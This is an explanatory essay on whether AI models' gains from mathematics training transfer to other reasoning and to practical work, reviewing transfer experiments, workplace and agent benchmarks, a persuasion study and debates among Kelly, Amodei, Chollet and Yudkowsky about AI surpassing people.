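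Imitation may do more damage because it changes more of what the model writes. When Huan and colleagues asked for an email resigning from a job, the copy trained with rewards ranked 14 word fragments differently from the starting model, and the copy trained by imitation ranked 158 differently. The changes from imitation included "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a difficult proof but not in a resignation email. However, the learning rate was fifty times higher during imitation, so each training step could change the parameters far more. A gap that large may be normal for the two methods, but it could account for part of the difference.

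### What the other open models show

Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and listed the index for 15.

| Training | Models | Improved on other reasoning tests | Improved on tests needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Rewards | 6 | 6 | 5 |

According to one paper, most models that succeed in mathematics fail to carry their gains to other domains. Its figures support this for tests that need little reasoning, but 14 of the 15 models improved on reasoning tests outside mathematics, which cover science, programming, planning and health care.

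The table may also make imitation look worse than it is. Seven of the nine models trained by imitation started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, so they had more ability to lose. All six models trained with rewards started from models without that training. The controlled experiment avoids this problem because both copies started from the same model, and imitation still did worse.

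### Long solutions and short ones

Training a model by imitation does not always narrow its abilities. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the effect depends heavily on what the model imitates.

Researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on short worked solutions mixed with ordinary conversation. Each did worse on six of eight general reasoning tests, usually by less than three points. Further pretraining on mathematical text improved one model's scores on six of the eight tests and another's on four.

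Training on long solutions, in which the writer checks each step and sometimes starts again, worked much better. LIMO, a 32-billion-parameter model, was trained on only 817 of them, all in mathematics, and improved on all six general tests that Zhou and colleagues gave it. On logic-grid puzzles, where the solver has to work out who lives in which house, its score rose from 26 to 45 per cent. Its answers to these puzzles also became about four times as long.

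To find out whether the length of the solutions mattered, Zhou and colleagues took about 1,000 long solutions, mostly to mathematics problems, that had been used to train a similar model. They kept the questions the same and had another AI system shorten the solutions. On a test of logical reading, training on the long solutions had raised the model's score from 65 to 74 per cent, but training on the short ones lowered it to 60. Training on the short solutions lowered the model's scores on five of the six general tests.

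Training on 817 mathematics problems probably taught LIMO to work at length and check itself, which it could then do on any problem. It is unlikely to have taught LIMO much about logic grids. This would be transfer of a general method, like a physicist's habit of checking a formula at extreme values. Huan and colleagues' figures are compatible with this, since LIMO gained on other reasoning tests but lost slightly on tests where long reasoning is less useful.

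In Zhou and colleagues' tests, rewarding models for correct mathematics also mostly improved their performance on other tasks. One 32-billion-parameter model's score for writing short programs rose from 80 to 91 per cent, but the score of a smaller model that specialised in mathematics fell from 64 to 51 per cent.

### When other subjects improve mathematics

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training a model in other subjects generally helped it with mathematics more than training in mathematics helped it with those subjects. This suggests that mathematics isn't special. They used reinforcement learning to train four copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, each on 5,000 problems from one domain. The domains included logic problems about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and puzzles of 36 other kinds. The table gives each copy's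 gain in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Stories about liars improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics problems did. Logic and puzzles, on the other hand, improved mainly with their own training. (Bassok and Holyoak's students showed a different asymmetry, carrying algebra over to physics but rarely the other way.)

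Yang and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data contained plenty of mathematics but fewer liar puzzles, so that almost any practice at reasoning helped the model use the mathematics it had already learned. They did not test this, but it would explain why the mathematics score rose so easily. It also suggests that much of what looks like learning mathematics in these experiments is learning to use mathematics from pretraining.

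After training in mathematics, the model's science score rose from 10.7 to 19.6 per cent, still below the score of about 25 per cent expected from guessing on questions with four options. The model may have learned to give its answer in the right form more often without getting any better at science.

Training in mathematics could even make the model worse at science, an effect called negative transfer, but this depended on the order of training. A copy trained only on science scored 38.3 per cent on the science test, then fell to 25.4 per cent after further training in mathematics. A copy trained in mathematics first and then in science scored 40.8 per cent.

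### A mathematician that cannot program

In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) used far more training and found no useful transfer. They trained some models to imitate solutions from a collection of 3.2 million in mathematics, and others from a collection of about 2.6 million in programming. The 14-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 92.5 per cent on a standard mathematics test and zero on a programming test. The programming model of the same size scored 60.3 per cent on that programming test and 0.1 per cent in mathematics. Smaller models also failed in the subject they were not trained on.

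A score of zero is suspicious, because the starting model scored 13.6 per cent in mathematics before it learned any programming. The training must have removed that ability or hidden it. Hassid and colleagues required mathematical answers in a box and programs between special marks, and a model trained only to write programs might not have produced a box. When they accepted an answer anywhere in the response, the starting model's score rose from 13.6 to 56.5 per cent. The models that scored zero could not do the other task as set, but they may not have lost all ability at it.

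The amount of training may explain why these models failed and LIMO didn't. LIMO was trained on 817 solutions and kept most of its existing abilities. Zhou and colleagues report that a model trained on hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples may no longer be able to follow instructions about anything else.

Hassid and colleagues also trained models that had no pretraining and no exposure to ordinary text. One with 14 billion parameters solved 51 per cent of the problems on the programming test, compared with 60 per cent for its pretrained counterpart. A model can therefore do well in a demanding field with almost no training outside it. A person has to learn to read before becoming a programmer, which is one reason to be careful about interpreting a model's score as if a person had earned it.

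### Learning from a teacher

Developers sometimes combine the two methods. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own attempt, as in reinforcement learning, and a stronger teacher model computes whether it was more or less likely than the student to write each word. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong et al., 2026) found that the choice of teacher model could matter more than the subject of the questions used to train the student model. Students trained only on mathematics approached their teacher's level in programming, and students trained on programming or science approached its level in mathematics. When a teacher was worse at science than its student, the student's science score fell, whether the questions were about mathematics or science. Problems that the teacher had failed all four times were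 as useful as those it always solved, so the student can't have been learning mainly from correct answers.

This worked well only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. With a teacher from a different base model, students improved mainly in the subject they practised. In one experiment, a student had a mathematics teacher from a different base model and a science teacher from its own base model. The more questions the mathematics teacher supervised, the worse the student did at mathematics, because the science teacher was also very good at mathematics and was easier to learn from.

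In these experiments, programming improved after training on mathematics questions because the model acquired the ability from its teacher, which could already program. A developer might mistakenly credit the mathematics.

### From small models to the largest

The models in these five studies have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The most capable models are probably much larger, though their developers rarely publish sizes. Developers also train those models on many subjects together, often with several methods in sequence, and none of the experiments reproduces these conditions.

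Larger models may lose less of their ability at other tasks. Huan and colleagues tested two pairs of imitators trained by the same recipe, each with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter one. On tests needing little reasoning, the index was higher for the larger model in both pairs, rising from −166 to −37 in one and from −35 to −25 in the other. On reasoning tests outside mathematics, it rose with size in the first pair and fell in the second. Two pairs are too few to predict what would happen in a much larger model.

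Some conclusions seem more likely to hold for models of any size. Training on one subject can improve or worsen performance in others, depending on the method as well as the subject. It would be rash to assume that the best-known systems owe their skill in other fields to mathematics, or that Hassid and colleagues' zeros mean mathematics contributed nothing.

### Why the same models lead on so many tests

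Outside these experiments, models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well at programming, science and much else. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has found strong correlations between benchmark scores even across different subjects. These correlations can be summarised as a common factor, similar to general ability in people. Both describe a pattern in scores without explaining its cause.

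Epoch's Capabilities Index uses the pattern to place models on a single scale, even if they have taken different tests. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and finds the values that best fit the known scores. In simplified form,

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half the questions right. If a is 1 and the model is two units above the difficulty, it should get about 88 per cent.

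One number per model can fit mathematics and programming scores well only if the two are correlated, but they can be correlated even when training in one subject doesn't improve the other. Suppose a developer trains this year's model on a million mathematics problems and a million programming problems, and next year's on three million of each. If each kind of problem improves only its own subject, next year's model will still be better at both, so the scores will be perfectly correlated across the two models without any transfer.

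According to Hassid and colleagues, after someone publishes a hard benchmark, developers collect or create similar problems in many subjects for the next round of training. Newer models may also have more parameters and more pretraining, which could improve their performance in every subject at once. That would be a real gain in general capability, but training in mathematics would not have caused it.

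The pattern can disappear when researchers train each model on a single subject. Someone who had seen only Hassid and colleagues' two specialist models would think that a model could be good at mathematics or programming but not both.

A hospital choosing between two general-purpose AI models could still reasonably take a higher mathematics score as a sign that one will also do better on tests in other subjects. But a developer can't infer from this correlation that training a model on more mathematics problems would improve its answers to medical questions.

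## Do AI systems that master theory also solve practical problems?

We expect someone who can solve research problems in mathematics to manage an expenses claim too. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks people reason about machines in the same way and are often wrong. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), he distinguished performance, which is doing a particular task well, from competence, which is the wider ability we would infer if a person had done that task.

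Inferring practical ability from theoretical ability usually works for people because their abilities tend to go together. Anyone who has learned advanced mathematics has also spent years reading instructions, asking for help and finding out why a form was returned. An AI model may have had no such experience. Hassid and colleagues' programming model scored almost nothing in mathematics, which would be very odd for a human programmer.

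Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and claims that language models don't reason at all. His distinction doesn't depend on this being true. Even if a model reasoned very well about mathematics, we would still have to test it on expenses claims to know whether it could handle them.

Some AI systems have mastered a good deal of theory. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the figure as 98 per cent. But each of these problems has a definite answer that a program can check, unlike most problems at work.

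### Work that arrives as a file

The tests closest to office work give a model a request and some files, and people judge the result. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI study, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, to write tasks based on their own work. A task takes an expert about seven hours and might produce a report, a spreadsheet or slides. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's version with a human expert's, without being told which was which.

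Graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the human's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. They spent over an hour on each comparison on average but agreed with each other only 71 per cent of the time, so quality was partly a matter of opinion.

That score is a year old, and newer models very probably do better. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own version of the test, ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first in June 2026, with a rating of 1890. The rating compares models with each other, so it doesn't show how often Opus 4.8 would beat a professional. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that models had improved steadily across many kinds of work, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few.

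GDPval leaves out much of what makes work difficult. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that each request contains the full context, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. When they gave a model less context, it did worse. They also excluded tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge or on communication between people. In a GDPval task, the physicist in the hospital would receive the arrival figures and write a report on the queue. She would not have to find the figures or persuade anyone to act on the report.

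Models do much worse on whole freelance projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for paying clients. Half had taken more than 11.5 hours. One client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a stone of a different shape, and another, a tree-care company, wants an animated advertisement about a minute long. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

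An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running programs and opening files. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Those projects were worth only about 1.2 per cent of the total value, so Manus had mostly succeeded at cheaper ones. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent.

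Better models may not account for all of the sixfold increase in under a year. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* says the original agents could spend up to $30 on each project. Later agents had $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. They also worked with a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would, which the Center for AI Safety says improved the results.

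The early failures were often basic. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, or drew a house that changed from one view to the next. Later failures can be harder to spot. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tested might have missed this, since it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 per cent.

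Agents also succeeded at some projects from the start. They separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, made sound effects for a retro video game, designed logos and wrote reports.

AI could get a perfect score on either test and still be unable to do a whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team. Freelancers can also use AI themselves, so it could affect their work even if it scores low on these tests. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published in November 2026, reports that AI-related projects on the freelance site Upwork have larger budgets and involve more hours of work.

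### Filling in the expenses claim

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) includes an expense claim among its 108 tasks. The agent has to follow a tutorial, use an awkward old website, find the right amount among messy receipts, and check the order against emails and bank records. It also needs employee information that appears only in an earlier report. While it works, a new email changes the task. The agent then has to notice an inconsistency that only the user can explain, and ask the user about it.

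A typical task in the set takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The researchers score each result with an average of 27 checks. This scoring gives two very different figures for Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent they tested in June 2026.

| Score for Claude Opus 4.8 | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed in full | 20.6% |
| Average score with credit for partly completed tasks | 54.8% |

The lower figure is the relevant one for most practical purposes. For example, an employer won't pay an expenses claim with the right receipts but the wrong employee number.

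Small errors add up over many steps. If an agent passed each of 27 checks with probability 0.95, and the checks were independent, it would complete the whole task with probability

0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25.

The agent completed a fifth of the tasks. If it had passed each check independently with a probability of 0.548, it would have completed almost none, so it must have done some tasks well throughout and others badly.

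On an older test whose tasks take a person about two minutes, the same model scored 83.5 per cent. It could already click, type and use ordinary software, so the longer tasks must have exposed other weaknesses. Agents forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived while they worked, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check the result. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on finding and correcting their own mistakes.

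Astra seems to be better at this. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes a task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took nearly twice as long. Astra's score probably includes credit for partly completed tasks, because GPT-5.5 had fully completed only about 13 per cent a few months earlier. If so, the comparable figure is 54.8 per cent, not 20.6. The comparison is still rough, because OpenAI ran the test itself and may have used different settings.

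### Research without an answer key

AI models know a great deal of machine-learning theory. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could use that knowledge to do new research. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how far people can control the "personas" that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles its training data.

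Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model usage credit, powerful computers and web access. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the findings. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and worked out why rented computers kept crashing. This surprised the study's collaborators, since 9 of the 11 who answered a question about it beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

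The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, but they tested each one on a small, often artificial dataset and gave up when it failed. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after 5. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on that question himself, called this "a huge leap".

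The agents had some warning. Each could send drafts to another copy of the model that acted as a reviewer, and in 15 rounds of revision this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It also raised Nguyen's objection that the failure of six hand-designed measures doesn't show that nothing else would work. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half their credit unspent. But the reviewer had no good paper to judge, so we can't tell whether it would have rejected everything.

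Research of this kind is an ill-structured problem, because the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. The agents knew enough theory to propose a sensible experiment, but seem to have been poor at judging whether its result answered the question.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But the faults they describe don't sound like matters of taste, and GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues have not yet published results for newer models.

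### Does a model's knowledge help someone else act?

Most people who use a chatbot carry out its advice themselves, so a chatbot that can give the right answer may still not help them. Bean and colleagues tested this with about 1,300 members of the British public. Each read a description of a medical problem, then said what might be wrong and whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Some could ask a chatbot, while the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

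The models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People using the same models named one in fewer than 35 per cent of cases, and were no better at deciding what to do than people without the models. Many left out symptoms the chatbot needed to know about, or didn't act on its correct suggestions.

The models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions. But getting information from a patient is a separate skill, and models still seemed weak at it in a more recent test. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models with 14 medical trainees and 8 experts in simulated psychiatric consultations. The trainees beat the strongest model built for medicine by an average of 27 percentage points on five objective measures. The best models scored higher than the experts for expressing empathy and choosing treatment,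 but lower for professional interviewing.

Laboratory work also requires manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without help from AI models available in mid-2025, and found no significant difference between the groups on its main outcome.

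The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the models, because very few people in either group completed the whole series of tasks. But it does show that a model that beats experts on written tests doesn't reliably give a beginner a large advantage. Collins's laser builders had much the same trouble with written descriptions.

### Half a million lines of code

AI systems have also done practical work that would be hard to dismiss as an exercise. Agents ported Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript, in 11 days under a single engineer. Porting means rewriting a program so that it does the same things in a different language or on a different system. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, so the agents got through an average of about

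535,496 ÷ 11 ≈ 48,700 lines a day.

Reading that much at one line per second would take 13 and a half hours a day, so the engineer can't have checked every line closely and must have relied heavily on running the program to see whether it worked.

Porting a program suits AI well because the old program shows most of what the new one should do. If the two versions give different outputs for the same input, something is wrong, and an agent can look for the fault without asking anybody. The work is also easy to divide, since many parts of a large program can be rewritten and tested separately. Porting half a million lines is still a considerable achievement, because it would normally take a team of programmers a long time, and one mistake in the wrong place can stop a whole program from working.

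One successful port doesn't show how often such projects succeed, because people are more likely to publicise a port that works than one they abandon. The engineer may also have contributed a lot. Brooks argues that most successful AI systems have a person nearby who compensates for their mistakes, often without anyone noticing.

### Better than professional fundraisers

Persuading strangers to give money seems a very different kind of work, in which experience with people should matter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations for various causes.

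In one experiment, canvassers and an AI both tried to change people's opinions. The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 percentage points on average and the AI by about 12.8. The difference of 5.9 points, with an uncertainty range of 4.3 to 7.5, is unlikely to be due to chance. In another experiment, the AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real money for charity.

This is a practical result because the money changed hands. It also suggests that AI can do work whose outcome depends partly on other people's decisions. Nobody gave the model a formula for generosity, and it had to respond to whatever each person wrote.

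But the experiment used typed conversations, which probably favoured the AI. A model can produce a long, well-informed reply in seconds, while a canvasser used to talking on doorsteps has to type and can't use her voice or face. The participants had also agreed to take part, so neither side had to get a busy stranger to stop and listen. The result applies directly to fundraising by chat, but it doesn't show that the model could run a fundraising campaign, which also involves choosing a cause, training volunteers and dealing with complaints. Brooks warned against inferring competence at a whole job from performance on one part of it.

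### What separates the successes from the failures?

| Task | How anyone knows it succeeded | Did the AI have the information it needed? | What other people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | One correct answer | Yes | Nothing | 97.6% correct |
| Porting Bun | It works as before | Nearly all | Supervise | Done in 11 days |
| Raising donations | Money given | Probably | Decide to give | Nearly three times the canvassers' result |
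| GDPval | Experts compare the work | Yes | Nothing | As good or better in 47.6% (2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | A client would accept it | Yes | Nothing | 15.8% accepted |
| OSWorld 2.0 | About 27 checks | Not at the start | Sometimes answer a question | 20.6% completed in full |
| New AI research | Experts' judgement | It had to create it | Nothing | Both papers rejected |
| Advising the public on symptoms | The right condition and action | Only what the user typed | Describe the problem, then decide | No better than without AI |

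These comparisons can't isolate a cause, because the tasks differ in many ways and the researchers used models of different ages, but some explanations fit the results better than others.

A clear test of success seems to help mainly when a failure also shows what to change. If a new version of a program gives the wrong output, the agent knows where to start looking. The research agents had plenty of criticism, much of it sound, but knowing that an experiment proves little doesn't show which experiment would prove more. Checking had a small benefit on GDPval. When Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI told GPT-5 to inspect its files as images and correct any faults, graders preferred its work about 5 percentage points more often.

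Longer tasks aren't always harder for AI. On OSWorld 2.0, the completion rate falls almost to zero for the longest tasks. But on the Remote Labor Index, the success rate doesn't fall as projects take people longer, and the port of Bun was far longer than anything in either test. The time a person needs may be a poor measure of how hard a task is for AI. A model can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music. Long tasks are probably hardest when each step depends on details from earlier ones, as in the expenses claim, and easier when the agent can finish and test one part at a time.

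Missing information explains several of the failures better than length does. In Bean and colleagues' study, the model needed symptoms that only the user could supply. In OSWorld 2.0, an agent may need to ask a question or notice a new email. Brooks draws a similar contrast between chess, where a program never meets an unexpected piece, and driving, where a car may meet a tumbleweed, a blizzard or a sheet of styrofoam. GDPval and FrontierMath are closer to chess because nearly everything relevant is in the request.

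The donations show that depending on other people is not always an obstacle. The person in that conversation only had to make one decision, and the AI could see each reply and adjust. Advice about symptoms required more of the user, who had to know what to mention, understand the answer and choose between several actions. A hospital rota requires even more, since dozens of people have to agree to it and follow it for months. None of these tests includes that kind of cooperation.

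The tests also leave out nearly all physical work. Hong and colleagues' trial is the exception, but people did the physical work in it. If a hospital keeps no record of when patients arrive, for example, a person has to stand at the door and count them. A model could probably then calculate how fast the queue will grow, and might write a better report on it than the physicist.

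## Does the human record show that AI cannot surpass people across tasks?

A sceptic about AI could combine the evidence about people with the evidence about machines like this:

1. Mastering a theory does not make people competent in other domains.
2. AI's most striking results are in theory.
3. So these results give no reason to expect AI to surpass people across tasks.

The claim about people is roughly right but too strong. Algebra students used their formulas in physics, and graduate training in psychology improved students' reasoning about everyday life. The claim about AI is also roughly right. Late in 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, said he believed he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, with help from the chatbot Claude. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported the following week that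 his claim was still unverified.

The conclusion is slightly too strong, because a high mathematics score can indicate a generally better model even if the mathematics didn't cause its other abilities. "Little reason" would be fairer than "no reason".

Even with these corrections, the argument only removes one reason for thinking that AI will surpass people, which doesn't show that it can't. To show that, the sceptic would need a premise about the limits of AI, and studies of physicists and chess players don't provide one.

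### An AI need not transfer anything

The main reply to the sceptic is that an AI could learn each domain separately. A person who took ten years to master each of 50 domains would need 500 years, but a developer can train one model on all of them together. Hassid and colleagues' models became good at programming while learning almost nothing else, which shows that a model can learn a demanding subject with little help from other subjects.

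The developer can then copy the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that every new person has to start from scratch. If one physicist takes fifteen weeks to learn hospital scheduling, an equally able colleague will also take about fifteen weeks, but a copy of a model already trained to do it needs no time to learn. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so has a stake in the subject, imagines in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, some with extra training for particular tasks.

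Keeping every skill in one system may be harder than learning each skill separately. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a small model that had learned science got worse at it after training in mathematics. Developers can mix the subjects during training, or keep several specialised models and add a program that chooses between them. ChatGPT has used a simple version of the second approach since 2025, when GPT-5 began to switch automatically between models that answer quickly and models that reason for longer.

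A program that chooses between specialists still has to recognise which one a problem needs, and most readers of the general's story failed at that kind of recognition. Some work also can't be divided among specialists. A nurse may have to consider a patient's symptoms, a colleague's tiredness and the number of free beds in a single decision.

### What separate training needs

The sceptic can answer that separate training needs examples and feedback from every domain. Some domains, such as the board game Go, provide plenty. In three days, the program AlphaGo Zero learned to beat the best human players by playing against itself. Every game of Go has a clear winner, and a computer can start the next one at once.

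A hospital rota might take a month to try out, so an AI learning to design rotas would get twelve results a year from one hospital. A thousand hospitals could provide 12,000, but all of them would have to agree, and a rota that works in one might fail in another. If each trial depended on the result of the last, ten trials would take ten months no matter how many copies of the AI were running.

Some of the knowledge is also tacit, so the AI would have to learn it from the staff or from practice. Feedback can arrive very late. A hospital that changes how it trains nurses may not know for five years whether fewer of them resign.

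The sceptic's answer is a good reason to expect AI to improve faster at some tasks than at others, but a weaker reason to think practical domains are out of reach, because people also have to learn from slow feedback. A nurse may have worked in only two or three hospitals. An AI trained on records from a thousand hospitals might make better decisions than she does about many patients, even though the records leave out much of what she notices.

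### When thinking is not the obstacle

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) thinks that people who expect superhuman AI to transform the world overrate thinking. He calls this "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody could work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature, he argues, because the necessary experiments haven't been done. Those experiments would also take time, because cells grow at their own speed. Physicists a thousand times cleverer would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles.

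Simulations don't remove the problem. Kelly says a simulation can run faster than the real thing only if it leaves something out, and someone then has to check, at the speed of the real thing, whether the omission mattered. Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age, which left out the flow of rock, shows how much an omission can matter.

But Perry found Kelvin's mistake mainly by thinking. Blackett's group saw the case for larger convoys in records the Admiralty already had. Sometimes the data are available and nobody has thought about them properly, so the practical question is how often that happens.

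Amodei approaches this question by borrowing an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He suggests asking in the same way about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a task would benefit from a little more of it. He lists five things that can limit those returns, which a hospital could illustrate like this:

| Limit | Amodei's example | In the hospital |
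|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells take a fixed time | A month's trial of a rota takes a month |
| Need for data | Physicists have too few collider results to choose between theories | Nobody recorded when patients arrived |
| Complexity | Small errors ruin long forecasts of chaotic systems | Nobody can say which night will bring a coach crash |
| Constraints from people | The law requires clinical trials | The consultants must agree to a new rota |
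| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | An ambulance ten miles away can't arrive at once |

Kelly and Amodei therefore agree about much, including the colliders. Kelly also expects AI to speed up science considerably, and says he could be wrong about the rest. They differ mainly over how often a lack of intelligence limits progress. Amodei thinks it often does in biology. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He adds that a small number of people make most of the major discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill. He believes that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.

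The CRISPR case is striking, but we can notice an idea that came late more easily than we can count the ideas that had to wait for an experiment. Researchers who make several discoveries may also have better laboratories and more money.

Amodei acknowledges that the physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists who moved into biology over the past 30 years did well but didn't transform it as people had hoped. He answers with a version of the separate-training reply. He is imagining an AI that does everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing people or robots to carry them out, whereas many biologists think of AI as an outsider that analyses their data.

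### How much faster could the work go?

The disagreement becomes clearer with some arithmetic. Suppose a share *w* of the time a project takes goes on waiting, for cells to grow or committees to meet, and the rest goes on thinking. If an AI thinks *s* times as fast and needs the same experiments and meetings, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s).

Suppose the physicist needs 20 weeks to shorten the hospital's waits, 4 for analysis and 16 for meetings and trials. Then *w* is 0.8, and an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast would finish only 1.25 times as fast, in just over 16 weeks.

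Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast, their field might progress 50 times as fast. With those numbers, the formula gives a *w* of about 0.02, so waiting would account for only about 2 per cent of the time. That may be reasonable for research done entirely on computers, though researchers also wait for computers to finish, but it would be far too low for most of medicine. Kelly's examples come mainly from biology and physics and Yudkowsky's from computing, so both may be right about their own examples.

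The formula leaves out one of the main advantages of thinking well. A better scientist may need three experiments where another needs ten, and may also find a way to use cells in a dish instead of live animals. Amodei expects AI to find more and more ways around the obstacles, but not around the laws of physics.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei gives no argument that AI will stop improving near the level of the best people. In a footnote that partly answers this, Amodei expects AI to build better AI, but thinks the effects will be smaller than people imagine because of these same limits. He therefore argues that extra intelligence will bring smaller benefits, but not that AI will stop getting more intelligent.

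He doesn't seem to have changed his mind much since. He repeated his definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged that essay entirely consistent with his earlier work.

### Octopuses, geniuses and the need for experience

The AI researcher François Chollet raised a more basic objection in his 2017 essay on the impossibility of an intelligence explosion. In AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he describes the idea he was questioning, which is that an AI able to solve problems in general could solve the problem of building a better AI, which could then do the same.

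Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist. Every mind is specialised for its own body, surroundings and problems, so a human brain placed in an octopus might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities. He concluded that nobody can make a mind arbitrarily intelligent by improving the brain alone, because its body and environment have to develop with it.

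He also cited a mathematical theorem, often called "no free lunch", that no method of solving problems beats chance when its results are averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky's reply is that most of those possible problems have no pattern at all, while the real world is full of patterns. He illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. An old rule for guessing the chance that the next flip will be heads is

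(heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2).

The rule starts at 50 per cent for every coin. If a coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, then after 100 typical flips the rule gives 74 ÷ 102 ≈ 72.5 per cent. Someone who knew the bias from the start would have done better for the first few flips, but hardly any better after that. The rule would have learned a coin with a 7 per cent chance of heads just as well, so it is general in a useful sense, although it can't do better than chance on a fair coin.

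Yudkowsky accepts that any general learner needs some experience of a new problem, but says it doesn't necessarily need a lot. That is fair, but the time needed to gather that experience depends on the problem. Collecting 100 results takes less than two minutes at one coin flip a second, but more than eight years at one hospital rota a month.

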